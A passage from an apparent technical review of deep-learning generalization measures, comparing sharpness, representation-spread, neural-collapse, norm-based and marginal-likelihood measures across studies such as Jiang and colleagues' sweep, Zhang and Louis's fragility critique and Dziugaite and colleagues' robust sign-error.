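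| Augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Width | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Depth | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| **Psi** | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average without dropout and augmentation | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Without dropout and augmentation, neuron spread outperforms sharpness by about 0.08 in both sets. Layer spread only matches sharpness on CIFAR-100 and does worse on CIFAR-10. Neuron spread is therefore better supported than layer spread, with a small advantage over sharpness in all three sets.

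### What augmentation does to the two kinds of measure

A score of −0.58 means that average sharpness ordered only about 21% of the augmentation pairs correctly. The augmented networks usually measured as sharper, although they generalized better. Adjusting the measure raised the score to 0.42, or 71% of pairs ordered correctly. Across the three sets and four versions of sharpness, the score for augmentation ranges from −0.62 to 0.77. Sharpness does not reliably predict the effect of augmentation, and technical details of the measurement can reverse its predictions.

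One possible explanation, which the sweep did not test, is that a network trained without augmentation can fit the 50,000 original images by a wide margin, so it may take larger changes to the weights to make it misclassify them. A network trained with augmentation also has to fit many altered versions of those images, so its margin on each one may be smaller.

The perfect scores of the representation measures also call for some caution, since any quantity that rose with augmentation in every pair would score 1. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that strong augmentation adds variation within each class and makes it harder for the network to draw the class together, which would increase spread. It also gives task difficulty as an influence, with variation within classes about 10⁻⁴ of the variation between classes on MNIST but larger than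 the variation between classes on a subset of ImageNet. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's networks also did not all stop at the same training loss, so greater spread could partly reflect a looser fit.

This objection is weaker for selectivity and silhouette, which compare images within a superclass. If every flower moved a little further from every other at random, roses would not become easier to tell from tulips. The subclass measures also scored 1, which suggests that augmentation made the groups themselves more distinct.

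### Neurons that specialize in a group

These predictions require only a few neurons, though finding the right ones requires examining all the neurons. With a single neuron per subclass, selectivity has a Psi of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for 30 neurons. In the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, neuron spread reaches 0.78 with one neuron for each of the ten classes, out of 960 to 1,440 in the network. Beyond a certain number, adding neurons steadily lowers the score, so only part of the network seems to separate any given group.

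Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tracked individual neurons while training a ResNet that reached 82.31% test accuracy on the superclasses. One neuron gradually came to separate rockets from the other vehicles in their superclass, although no label distinguished them. Rockets were an extreme case, but the neuron for rays, the subclass with the median selectivity, showed the same effect more weakly. Most of the difference between networks that generalized well and those that generalized badly appeared early in training.

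Carbonnelle looked for a mechanism in a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data in which each of two classes consisted of 15 known clusters. Individual neurons responded more and more strongly to some clusters of a class and less and less to the others, so different neurons specialized in different clusters. When he removed the ReLU activations, used a single hidden neuron or reduced the noise in the training data, the specialization disappeared and test accuracy fell from 96.1% to between 80% and 84%. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, but each change also affected other aspects of learning, and photographs don't divide into clusters as clearly as the artificial data did.

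### Can both versions be right?

For a single neuron, the two versions are in direct conflict. If all classes are equally large, the variance of its responses is the average variance within classes, *W*, plus the variance between class averages, *B*. The square of the neuron spread, averaged over classes, is therefore

*W* / (*W* + *B*)

With a *W* of 1 and a *B* of 4, *W*/(*W* + *B*) is 0.2. If training tightens the classes until *W* is 0.25, the ratio falls to about 0.06. The Davies-Bouldin index, which measures the scatter of each class relative to its distance from the others, also falls. The two versions then make opposite predictions about generalization.

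However, the Davies-Bouldin index uses all the activations in one layer, while neuron spread uses the 30 neurons anywhere in the network that vary most within the class. A layer's activations for trucks can cluster together overall even if a few of its neurons respond differently to fire engines and pickups.

Part of the disagreement may also come from looking at different layers. In Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's networks, all four measures tended to increase with depth, but the two spread measures fell sharply in the last hidden layer, while selectivity and silhouette did not. That layer apparently brings each class's representations closer together without erasing the groups within the class.

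Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, computed the Davies-Bouldin index at each layer of VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. All the networks had almost perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy averaged 85.99% with normalization and 79.44% without. Classes were generally more compact in the normalized networks, except in layers 11 and 12 of 13. By layer 13 the classes were close to completely separate in both kinds of network. These results support the claim that more compact classes go with better generalization, but only in some middle layers, and confirm that class separation in the last layer is a poor guide to generalization. However, this is a single comparison with four random starts for each kind of network, and the normalized networks were trained with a learning rate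 ten times higher.

The choice of layer can't fully reconcile the two versions, because the Davies-Bouldin index did best on CIFAR-10 in the third-from-last layer, where intraclass clustering is also strong. A fuller explanation is that a class can have little scatter and still have clear internal structure. Suppose the five kinds of flower have centres 1 apart, the images of each kind lie about 0.1 from their centre, and every other class is 20 away. The class as a whole is compact, yet the silhouette of its subclasses is close to 0.9. A network can therefore satisfy both versions by placing classes far apart and preserving small but clear differences within them.

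Carbonnelle's thesis adds a fifth measure that helps to connect the two. It moves gradually from one training image to another of the same superclass and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops on the way:

ratio = average drop between images of the same subclass / average drop between images of different subclasses

If the probability drops by 0.02 between two rockets and by 0.10 between a rocket and a tractor, the ratio is 0.2. This ratio only requires drops to be smaller within a subclass than across subclasses, while Natekar and Sharma's blending test would favor small drops everywhere, so a good network could meet both criteria. The ratio scored 1 for augmentation, like the other representation measures, but only 0.48 overall, about the same as the best sharpness measure.

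Neither team tested the other's measures on its own networks. Natekar and Sharma did try the silhouette score, but they treated each class as a single cluster, and they found that the Davies-Bouldin index worked better.

### Neural collapse

Compactness has an extreme form. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that if training continues after a network fits every training image, the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards a single point. The centres of the classes spread out evenly, the weights of the final layer line up with them, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre. They called this neural collapse and suggested that it improves generalization. The degree of collapse is usually measured by a variance ratio, which is near zero when collapse is almost complete:

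variance ratio = average squared distance from an image to its class centre / average squared distance from a class centre to the overall centre

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) computed the ratio separately for training and test images in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. It became very small on the training images in many of their experiments but never on the test images. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the networks' representations of test images became more compact and those of training images less so. The networks that generalized better therefore looked worse by a measure computed from training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran expect the training ratio to reach zero eventually for every training set size, so part of the difference comes from how long collapse takes. But a practical measure has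 to work on networks whose training has stopped.

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier evidence that collapse also occurs when the labels are random and the network generalizes no better than chance. Collapse in the last layer is therefore not in itself a sign of generalization. The paper proposes looking instead at how well intermediate layers separate the classes, which agrees with the pattern across layers described above.

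Theory links internal representations to generalization only under added conditions. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training leads to approximate neural collapse and low test error if the classes are well separated to begin with. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between within-class variance on the training images and on the whole population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of images per class, so halving it takes four times as many images.

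Hyperparameters also affect collapse directly. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks with different optimizers, learning rates, momentum and weight decay. In a typical case, a nine-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, their measure of variation within classes ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. The only difference between the two optimizers is that AdamW applies weight decay by shrinking the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the gradient. Two networks trained with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

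Compactness may be unreliable for comparing optimizers, because the type of weight decay can change it fivefold, and Zhao and colleagues did not examine whether generalization changes too. Layer spread may have a similar weakness, since its lowest score on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was for the optimizer.

### What survives the collapse

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether collapse erases the groups within a class. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the representations had apparently collapsed. They then divided each pair's images into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a new final layer to predict the clusters. After they matched clusters to classes, this layer assigned more than 93% of test images to the correct original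 class. If each pair's representations had shrunk to a single point, no final layer could have exceeded 50%.

The groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs, but they were less distinct when the merged classes were naturally similar. In a network trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, for example, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together.

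These results make the reconciliation much more plausible because they show compact classes and internal groups in the same layer of the same network. It is puzzling, though, that Yang and colleagues found the hidden groups in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, since neuron spread had its highest Psi, 0.84, in VGG networks. The comparison isn't exact because neuron spread can use neurons from any layer. Still, a neuron can vary widely within a class without dividing it into recognizable groups, so a high spread on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of intraclass clustering than the subclass scores on CIFAR-100.

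### Compactness and new classes

Later studies have not settled on one version of this view. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation between within-class variance and test accuracy in fine-tuned texture classifiers. Keeping the weights close to their starting values helped preserve collapse and control the generalization gap, which favors the compact version. Earlier work had found that more accurate architectures have representations with lower intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that this dimension ranged from 13 to 29 across 895 ImageNet classes and was almost unrelated to how accurately the network classified each class's training images.

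The strongest recent evidence against too much compactness comes from tests on classes that were not in the network's original training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. They then trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy performed markedly differently on the new classes.

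Their measures come from a formula for how many random directions are needed to keep *P* classes separable at least half the time:

*N* = *PD* / [Ψ(1 + 1/*R*²)]

*D* is the effective dimension of a class, *R* is its radius, and Ψ is a quantity between 0 and 1 called utility (unrelated to the granulated Kendall score). With ten classes, a dimension of 20, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.5, *N* is 200. Halving the dimension halves *N*, so lower-dimensional classes are easier to separate. Yet networks with lower dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes.

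Chou and colleagues checked this on 20 ImageNet architectures, each with two published sets of weights. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but the older set did better on other datasets when it had higher dimension and utility. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found a related pattern within single networks. When the test images came from a different source than the training images, classifiers built on the layer before the penultimate one consistently did better than those built on the penultimate layer.

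A network can have a small generalization gap but perform poorly on new classes, or the reverse. If it represents images of the same class very similarly, it loses some of the differences between them. This does little harm while the labels stay the same, because those differences don't affect the answer. But if the network learned to label both roses and tulips as flowers, the same differences would be useful for telling the two apart.

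## The view that weight-based measures are too fragile

Norms and sharpness depend on the particular weights that training produces, and Zhang and Louis argue in an October 2025 position paper that this makes many such measures unreliable. Modest changes to the learning rate, optimizer or stopping rule usually have little effect on a network's test error. Zhang and Louis reason that these changes should also have little effect on any measure that reflects what makes networks generalize, and they call a measure fragile if it fails this requirement.

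### A million-fold change in the path norm

Their main example is the path norm, which they consider one of the strongest norm-based measures because rescaling a ReLU network's layers doesn't change it. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
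|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the differences.

Ranking these networks by path norm would mostly sort them by optimizer and learning rate. This is consistent with the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, where path norm scored low for both.

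Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression. When a model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and the training method determines which one it reaches. One method may lead to weights with a small sum of squares, and another to weights with a small sum of absolute values. In linear regression, the kind of solution reached determines whether a given norm keeps growing with the training set or levels off. They think the optimizer and learning rate may similarly change the kind of solution ResNet-50 reaches, but they have not shown this for deep networks.

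Other measures had similar problems. In a DenseNet trained on Fashion-MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, the distance from initialization fell and then rose with more data under Adam, but declined steadily under SGD with momentum.

### Drift after the training set is fitted

A measure can also keep changing after a network labels every training image correctly. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, SGD at 0.01 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then declined slowly. Adam at 0.01 took about 114 epochs, and its path norm was still rising afterward. Over the whole run it climbed from roughly 0.01 to 1, although test error stayed on a similar scale.

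Raising the output scores further still lowers the cross-entropy at this stage. Zhang and Louis think that Adam amplifies this growth while SGD with momentum restrains it. They recommend comparing networks at the same milestone, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, and reporting how fast the measure changes afterwards:

slope = change in log(measure) / change in log(training time)

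With a slope of 0.5, the measure doubles each time training time quadruples.

Drift is less of a problem in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, who stopped every network at about the same loss. It also doesn't affect every measure. The inverse margin fell early in training and then stayed nearly constant under both optimizers.

### Measures that barely respond to the data

The PAC-Bayes measure |**w**|²/4σ² is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm is. But it took nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

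Corrupting the labels also had little effect on the measure. With 10,000 training images and Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, Zhang and Louis found that their version rose only from about 3.6 to 4.7 as they corrupted more labels. With SGD at the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimizer therefore made a much larger difference than corrupting the labels.

Guarantees that use compression, the approach behind the 16.6% bound that Wilson cites, can have a related weakness. In tests on CIFAR-10, the part of such a bound that represents the network's complexity stayed flat as the training set grew.

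These failures matter most to someone who wants to explain why some datasets are harder than others. A measure could give the same value on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and still correctly rank CIFAR-10 networks trained with different learning rates.

### Larger weights with identical predictions

Two networks with similar test errors may make different predictions, which might justify a measure taking different values for them. A stricter test changes the weights while keeping every prediction the same. Normalization makes this possible, because multiplying the weights of a normalized network by any positive number *c* leaves its outputs unchanged and divides the gradient by *c*.

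Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, used this to replace weight decay with a growing learning rate. Without momentum, an ordinary step with learning rate η and weight decay λ is

new **w** = (1 − ηλ)**w** − η × gradient

Now consider a second run without weight decay, whose weights are *c***w**. Its gradient is 1/*c* times as large. With a learning rate of η′, its step gives

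*c***w** − (η′/*c*) × gradient

This equals *c*′ times the ordinary result if *c*′ = *c*/(1 − ηλ) and η′ = *cc*′η. At each step, the second run's weights therefore grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ) relative to the first run's, and its learning rate grows by the square of that factor. Both runs compute the same function after every step.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the second run's weights are about seven times as large as the first's after 39,000 steps, and its learning rate is about 50 times as high. The rising rate offsets the growing weights. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* reports that when a network was trained without weight decay on an ordinary schedule, weight growth cut its effective learning rate to a tenth of its original value within 50 epochs.

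Zhang and Louis prove a version that keeps some weight decay but reduces it over time, so they can choose how fast the weights grow. With momentum of 0.9 and the settings above, their theorem allows growth of 11% per step, which would multiply the weights by more than 30,000 in 100 steps.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with normalized hidden layers and a frozen final layer, raising the growth rate increased the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10%.

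The PAC-Bayes result is surprising at first because a normalized layer with larger weights tolerates proportionally larger noise, which should leave |**w**|²/σ² unchanged. A likely reason is that the final layer was frozen. Its weights did not grow, so its noise tolerance would have limited σ for the whole network.

This is strong evidence against using raw weight sizes in normalized networks. It is weaker evidence against the norms in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, because folding batch normalization into the weights should cancel this kind of growth.

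### A score for instability

Zhang and Louis also propose a score for how much a measure varies among networks with nearly equal test error. It takes all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most some tolerance, such as one percentage point. If the measure is *C*₁ for one network and *C*₂ for the other,

instability = median over pairs of |ln *C*₁ − ln *C*₂|

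A score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two.

They trained three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimizers (Adam and SGD with momentum) and two stopping rules. With eight random starts for each combination, there were 224 networks per architecture and dataset. The table converts the published scores for a one-point tolerance into typical factors.

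| Measure | Median of the six groups | Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, magnitude-aware | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Flatness, magnitude-aware | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| PAC-Bayes, original | 1.68 | 1.51 | 1.79 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Path norm | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
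| Product of spectral norms | 3 × 10²⁸ | 38 | 3 × 10³³ |

A second version of the score separates the effect of hyperparameters from that of random starts by taking the median difference between networks with different settings and subtracting the median difference between networks that differ only in their random start. For the original PAC-Bayes measure, the adjusted score was 0.638 and the simple score was 0.516, so random starts do not explain the instability.

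The path norm is much more stable in Network-in-Network, the architecture Jiang and colleagues used, than in ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST. The position paper's main example is therefore close to a worst case.

The figures for the product of spectral norms are so large partly because the measure multiplies across many layers. In a network with about 50 layers, a factor of 3 × 10³³ corresponds to a factor of less than five per layer. Taking the 50th root of the product would divide the instability score by 50 without changing how the measure ranks any two ResNet-50s.

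Parameter count is perfectly stable, but only because learning rate, optimizer and stopping rule have no effect on it. It changes only with depth and width, so it can't predict the effects of learning rate, batch size, optimizer, weight decay, dropout or augmentation. Zhang and Louis themselves say that stability is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. The magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure may be stable partly because it is similarly insensitive, since a related bound in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues matched the parameter count's scores for depth and width.

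A fuller test would also compare this variation with how much the measure changes when test error changes. A measure that varies threefold among equally good networks could still be useful if it differed a thousandfold between good and bad ones.

### The probability that random weights fit the data

Zhang and Louis instead favor a bound that doesn't use the trained weights. It depends on the marginal likelihood *P*, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights labels every training image correctly. If *P* is relatively high, the architecture already favors functions that fit the data.

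Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved the bound for problems with two classes. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit all *n* training images, where each function's chance is proportional to how often random weights produce it:

−ln(1 − true error) < [ln(1/*P*) + ln *n* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (*n* − 1)

Here δ is the allowed probability of an unlucky training set, and γ that of an unlucky function.

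Suppose there are 10,000 training images and δ and γ are both 0.01. Averaged over all possible labellings, *P* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The bound is then just over 50%, no better than guessing. If *P* is 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ instead, the bound falls to 14.2%. Random weights still have almost no chance of fitting the images, but that chance is about 10²³⁵³ times higher than for an average labelling.

Researchers cannot estimate such a probability by drawing random networks, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. In this limit, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations depend on the architecture and the images.

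Working with functions also avoids the rescaling problem, since different weights that compute the same function count as one. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between the prior and the posterior is never larger for distributions over functions than for the corresponding distributions over weights. A PAC-Bayes bound over functions is therefore at least as tight as the corresponding bound over weights.

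They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It tracked differences between datasets and architectures well, including the difference between two ways of pooling a layer's outputs. In the newer experiments by Zhang and Louis, it also correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty.

Another of their tests shuffled the pixels of 10,000 MNIST training images. Using the same shuffle for every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, but it should hurt a convolutional network. Shuffling each image differently should destroy nearly all the useful information for both.

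| Network and pixels | Test error, SGD / Adam | Marginal-likelihood bound | Path norm, SGD / Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | 3.3% / 3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080 / 0.173 |
| Fully connected, same shuffle | 3.2% / 3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080 / 0.184 |
| Fully connected, different shuffles | 49.7% / 49.2% | 53.2% | 0.124 / 5.736 |
| ResNet-50, original | 2.2% / 1.6% | 10.1% | 2,980 / 0.173 |
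| ResNet-50, same shuffle | 6.0% / 4.6% | 17.0% | 3,375 / 0.016 |
| ResNet-50, different shuffles | 46.0% / 43.7% | 50.4% | 117 / 0.081 |

The bound changed as expected in every case. Under SGD, the ResNet-50 path norm was far lower for the useless images than for the original ones, and under Adam it was about half as large.

This robustness makes the bound much less useful for studying hyperparameters. The bound has the same value for every optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and it ignores weight decay, dropout and augmentation. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that it can't capture the effect of width either. That leaves only depth, so its Psi in the seven-hyperparameter sweep could be at most 1/7, or about 0.14. Zhang and Louis say that nobody should judge the bound by its ability to explain differences between optimizers, but those differences are a large part of what a sweep measures.

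### Objections and replies

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer influences which function the network learns. They agree that a measure should change when the function changes in a way that affects test error. They criticize measures that change sharply when only the scale of the weights changes, or when test error and predictions stay almost the same.

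This reply is convincing for the exponential learning-rate schedule, where the theorem guarantees identical predictions. It is weaker for the comparisons between SGD and Adam. On the original MNIST images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 2.2% with SGD and 1.6% with Adam. The difference is small in percentage points, but the SGD network made over a third more mistakes, which a measure might reasonably reflect. Still, it is hard to see why the path norm should differ by a factor of about 17,000.

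Critics could also object that the fragile measures are crude and that better versions exist, such as magnitude-aware sharpness or statistics on the whole distribution of margins. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several improved measures and still found reversed trends. They want researchers to report such tests for any new measure, but they do not claim that all weight-based measures are worthless.

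Their instability scores only partly support the critics, because the magnitude-aware measures vary much less than the original ones. The scores also omit magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, the most successful measure in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, and measures of internal representations. The case for fragility is therefore strongest for norms and has not been made for the omitted measures.

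Another objection is that the Gaussian process is an infinite-width approximation, while real networks have finite width, often train on augmented images, and learn new features during training. The bound also applies to a randomly drawn function, which may behave differently from the network someone uses. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and treat the bound as a reference point for testing other measures. If the bound stopped tracking test error in a setting where a weight-based measure still tracked it, they would count that as evidence for the weight-based measure.

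### What the theorem on tight bounds rules out

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* identifies a more general limit on how close a bound can come to the true error. Suppose there are *d* possible images, an architecture can produce every labelling of them, and the true labelling is random. The training set contains *n* of these images with their true labels.

One algorithm happens to favor the true labelling and makes no errors. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the training set. It is right on the *n* training images and guesses on the rest, so its average error is

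(*d* − *n*) / 2*d*

If the training set contains half the images, this is 25%. Over all possible true labellings, the two algorithms produce any given combination of training set and trained network equally often. An estimate that uses only the training set and the network therefore can't distinguish an error of 0 from one of about 25%, and it must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

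The theorem applies to any architecture with capacity *d* and at most *d*/2 training images. In this setting, no estimate that uses only the training set, the trained network and the architecture can be accurate for all algorithms and all data distributions. Such an estimate fails for roughly half the combinations of algorithm and labelling. The paper argues that the result covers bounds that use spectral norms, path norms or sharpness, but acknowledges that other researchers may disagree about which published bounds qualify.

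The theorem doesn't show that any particular bound is loose for SGD on photographs, or that a measure can't rank such networks correctly. Natural images and their labels are far from random, and SGD is only one algorithm. A bound can avoid the limit if it is restricted to specified data distributions or makes suitable assumptions about the algorithm.

However, knowing the algorithm is not always enough to estimate its error. The paper also studies algorithms that fit the training set and are built to favor some functions in a mathematical family with 11 labels. Each algorithm's true error is either zero or about 91%. Even with a full description of the algorithm, no method can estimate that error to within about 45 points with a probability above 60%, compared with 50% for choosing between the two values at random.

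Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect this limit to stability in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*. They show that algorithms whose built-in preferences make them unstable have no tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do. Stability here is about how the result of training changes when the training set changes, whereas Zhang and Louis test how a measure changes when the training procedure changes.

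## Whether average success is enough

Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, the best measure in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, correctly ordered about 76% of the pairs that differed in one hyperparameter. The mistakes could be spread evenly over all the settings or come from a minority in which sharpness is always wrong. Psi can't distinguish these cases because it averages a measure's success over settings and hyperparameters.

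Jiang and colleagues designed Psi to penalize measures that succeed on only one hyperparameter. Psi protects less against failure at particular values of a hyperparameter, because each hyperparameter's score in their grid is itself an average over up to 729 groups of three networks. A measure that ranked a tenth of these groups in reverse order and the rest perfectly would score 0.8 for that hyperparameter.

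Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalization is only "as strong as its weakest part", so they judge a measure by its worst failure over the settings the theory is supposed to cover.

### Environments and the robust sign-error

Here, an environment is a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in exactly one respect. One environment might pair networks of four blocks with networks of five, all with 200 channels and trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.001. The same change of depth at a learning rate of 0.01 is a different environment.

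Training starts from random weights, so each setting produces a range of networks. With μ for the measure and *g* for the gap, and with subscripts 1 and 2 for networks from the two settings,

sign-error = average over pairs of networks of [1 − sign(μ₂ − μ₁) × sign(*g*₂ − *g*₁)] / 2

A pair adds 0 if the measure orders it correctly, 1 if it orders it wrongly and ½ if there is a tie. The sign-error is therefore the share of pairs in the wrong order, with ties counted as half. Then

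robust sign-error = largest sign-error in any environment

The average sign-error carries the same information as Psi, apart from how the environments are weighted, because it equals (1 − Psi)/2. Taking the maximum instead can reverse the order of two measures, as in this invented example with ten environments:

| | Sign-error in nine environments | Sign-error in the tenth | Average | Equivalent Psi | Robust sign-error |
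|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Measure B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Measure A is much better than measure B on average. But if the tenth environment is the change from four to five blocks, A's prediction of whether a fifth block will help is always wrong. Measure B is mediocre in every environment but always better than guessing.

### Every measure failed somewhere

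Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures, most of them adapted from the earlier sweep, on networks of a similar Network-in-Network design. They varied five things:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Five, from 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Depth | Two, three, four, five or six blocks |
| Width | Five, from 200 to 400 channels |
| Training images | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 or SVHN |

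That makes 1,000 settings, and they trained ten networks at each, so any two settings give 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. There are 8,000 environments, or 16,000 if each is counted once in each direction. At 100 pairs each, those 16,000 account for the study's total of 1.6 million comparisons.

The study discarded the many comparisons that were too close to use and gave more weight to clearer differences among the rest. Under its formula, a pair three points apart counts about 14 times as much as a pair two points apart. It also dropped any environment whose remaining pairs carried less information than 12 equally weighted ones. This filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures, as expected if noise had caused some of the mistakes, but left the maximum sign-error unchanged.

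All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each ordered every usable pair wrongly in at least one environment. A constant would have scored better, at 0.5, because it ties on every pair. None of these measures therefore works in every environment, but we can't tell from the robust sign-error which is best, since all 24 scores are identical.

### Results for each change

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training images, which usually shrink the gap. This was partly because the study gave each measure the form √(*c*/*n*), where *n* is the number of images and *c* depends on the trained network. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images therefore lowers a measure unless *c* grows at least eightfold.

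Some measures based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in networks with two blocks and few channels. A product of norms can grow quickly because small changes multiply. If the norm of each of six layers rises by 20%, the product of their squares rises by a factor of 1.2¹², or about 8.9. The average sign-errors for training-set size were usually low, so looking only at the average could have hidden these failures.

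The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. Every measure failed completely in at least one depth environment, and many failed in most of them. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, including magnitude-aware flatness measured with random noise. This flatness measure did well on changes from three to four blocks but failed completely from four to five. From three to six, it failed in some environments but showed signs of reliability, and from five to six, too few clear differences remained to judge it. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.

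Width was no easier, with robust sign-errors close to 1 for all measures, though few of its environments survived the noise filter.

For changes in learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others. This seems to conflict with the earlier sweep, in which the path norm scored only 0.049 for learning rate and magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness scored 0.762. Nakai and colleagues measured sign-errors for Network-in-Network classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They found that many measures did no better than chance on average when the learning rate changed, but a broad range of measures did well when weight decay changed. How well a measure predicts the effect of the learning rate seems to depend heavily on what else is in the sweep and on which test images are used to calculate the generalization gap.

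### Why the two studies disagree about depth

The two studies differ even more on depth. In Jiang and colleagues' sweep, the path norm scored 0.934 for depth, a sign-error of about 0.03, and magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness scored 0.824, or about 0.09. In Dziugaite and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, no measure did much better than chance when depth changed, even on average. The choice between average and worst case therefore can't explain the disagreement.

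Dziugaite and colleagues give three reasons why the two sets of results are not directly comparable: their main analysis combines CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they filter out noisy comparisons, and they trained different kinds of networks. The first doesn't explain the disagreement, which remains when they analyse CIFAR-10 alone. The second would probably have the opposite effect, because noise usually makes a measure look worse, so the unfiltered study should have had the lower scores.

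The remaining difference is in the networks themselves. Two-thirds of the settings in the earlier grid used dropout, while the later study used neither dropout nor weight decay. Many of the later networks also trained on only a fraction of the images, and Dziugaite and colleagues report that their smaller networks overfitted CIFAR-10 badly. Deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps in the earlier sweep, so a measure could score well on depth just by consistently falling as blocks were added. If depth had a less regular effect in the later networks, the same measure would have scored much lower there.

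The earlier sweep changed depth only by doubling the number of blocks, from two to four and from four to eight, while the later one also compared neighboring depths. In the earlier design, the outputs of a four-block network already depend on almost the whole image. If the later networks shrink the image in the same way, a fourth block still widens the part of the image that each output depends on, but a fifth only adds layers. This could explain why magnitude-aware flatness worked for the first of these steps and failed for the second, but the study did not test this explanation.

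In both studies, the path norm and measures based on PAC-Bayes flatness predicted generalization fairly well on average, spectral norms predicted it badly, and most measures did poorly when network width varied.

### Simpson's paradox in pooled networks

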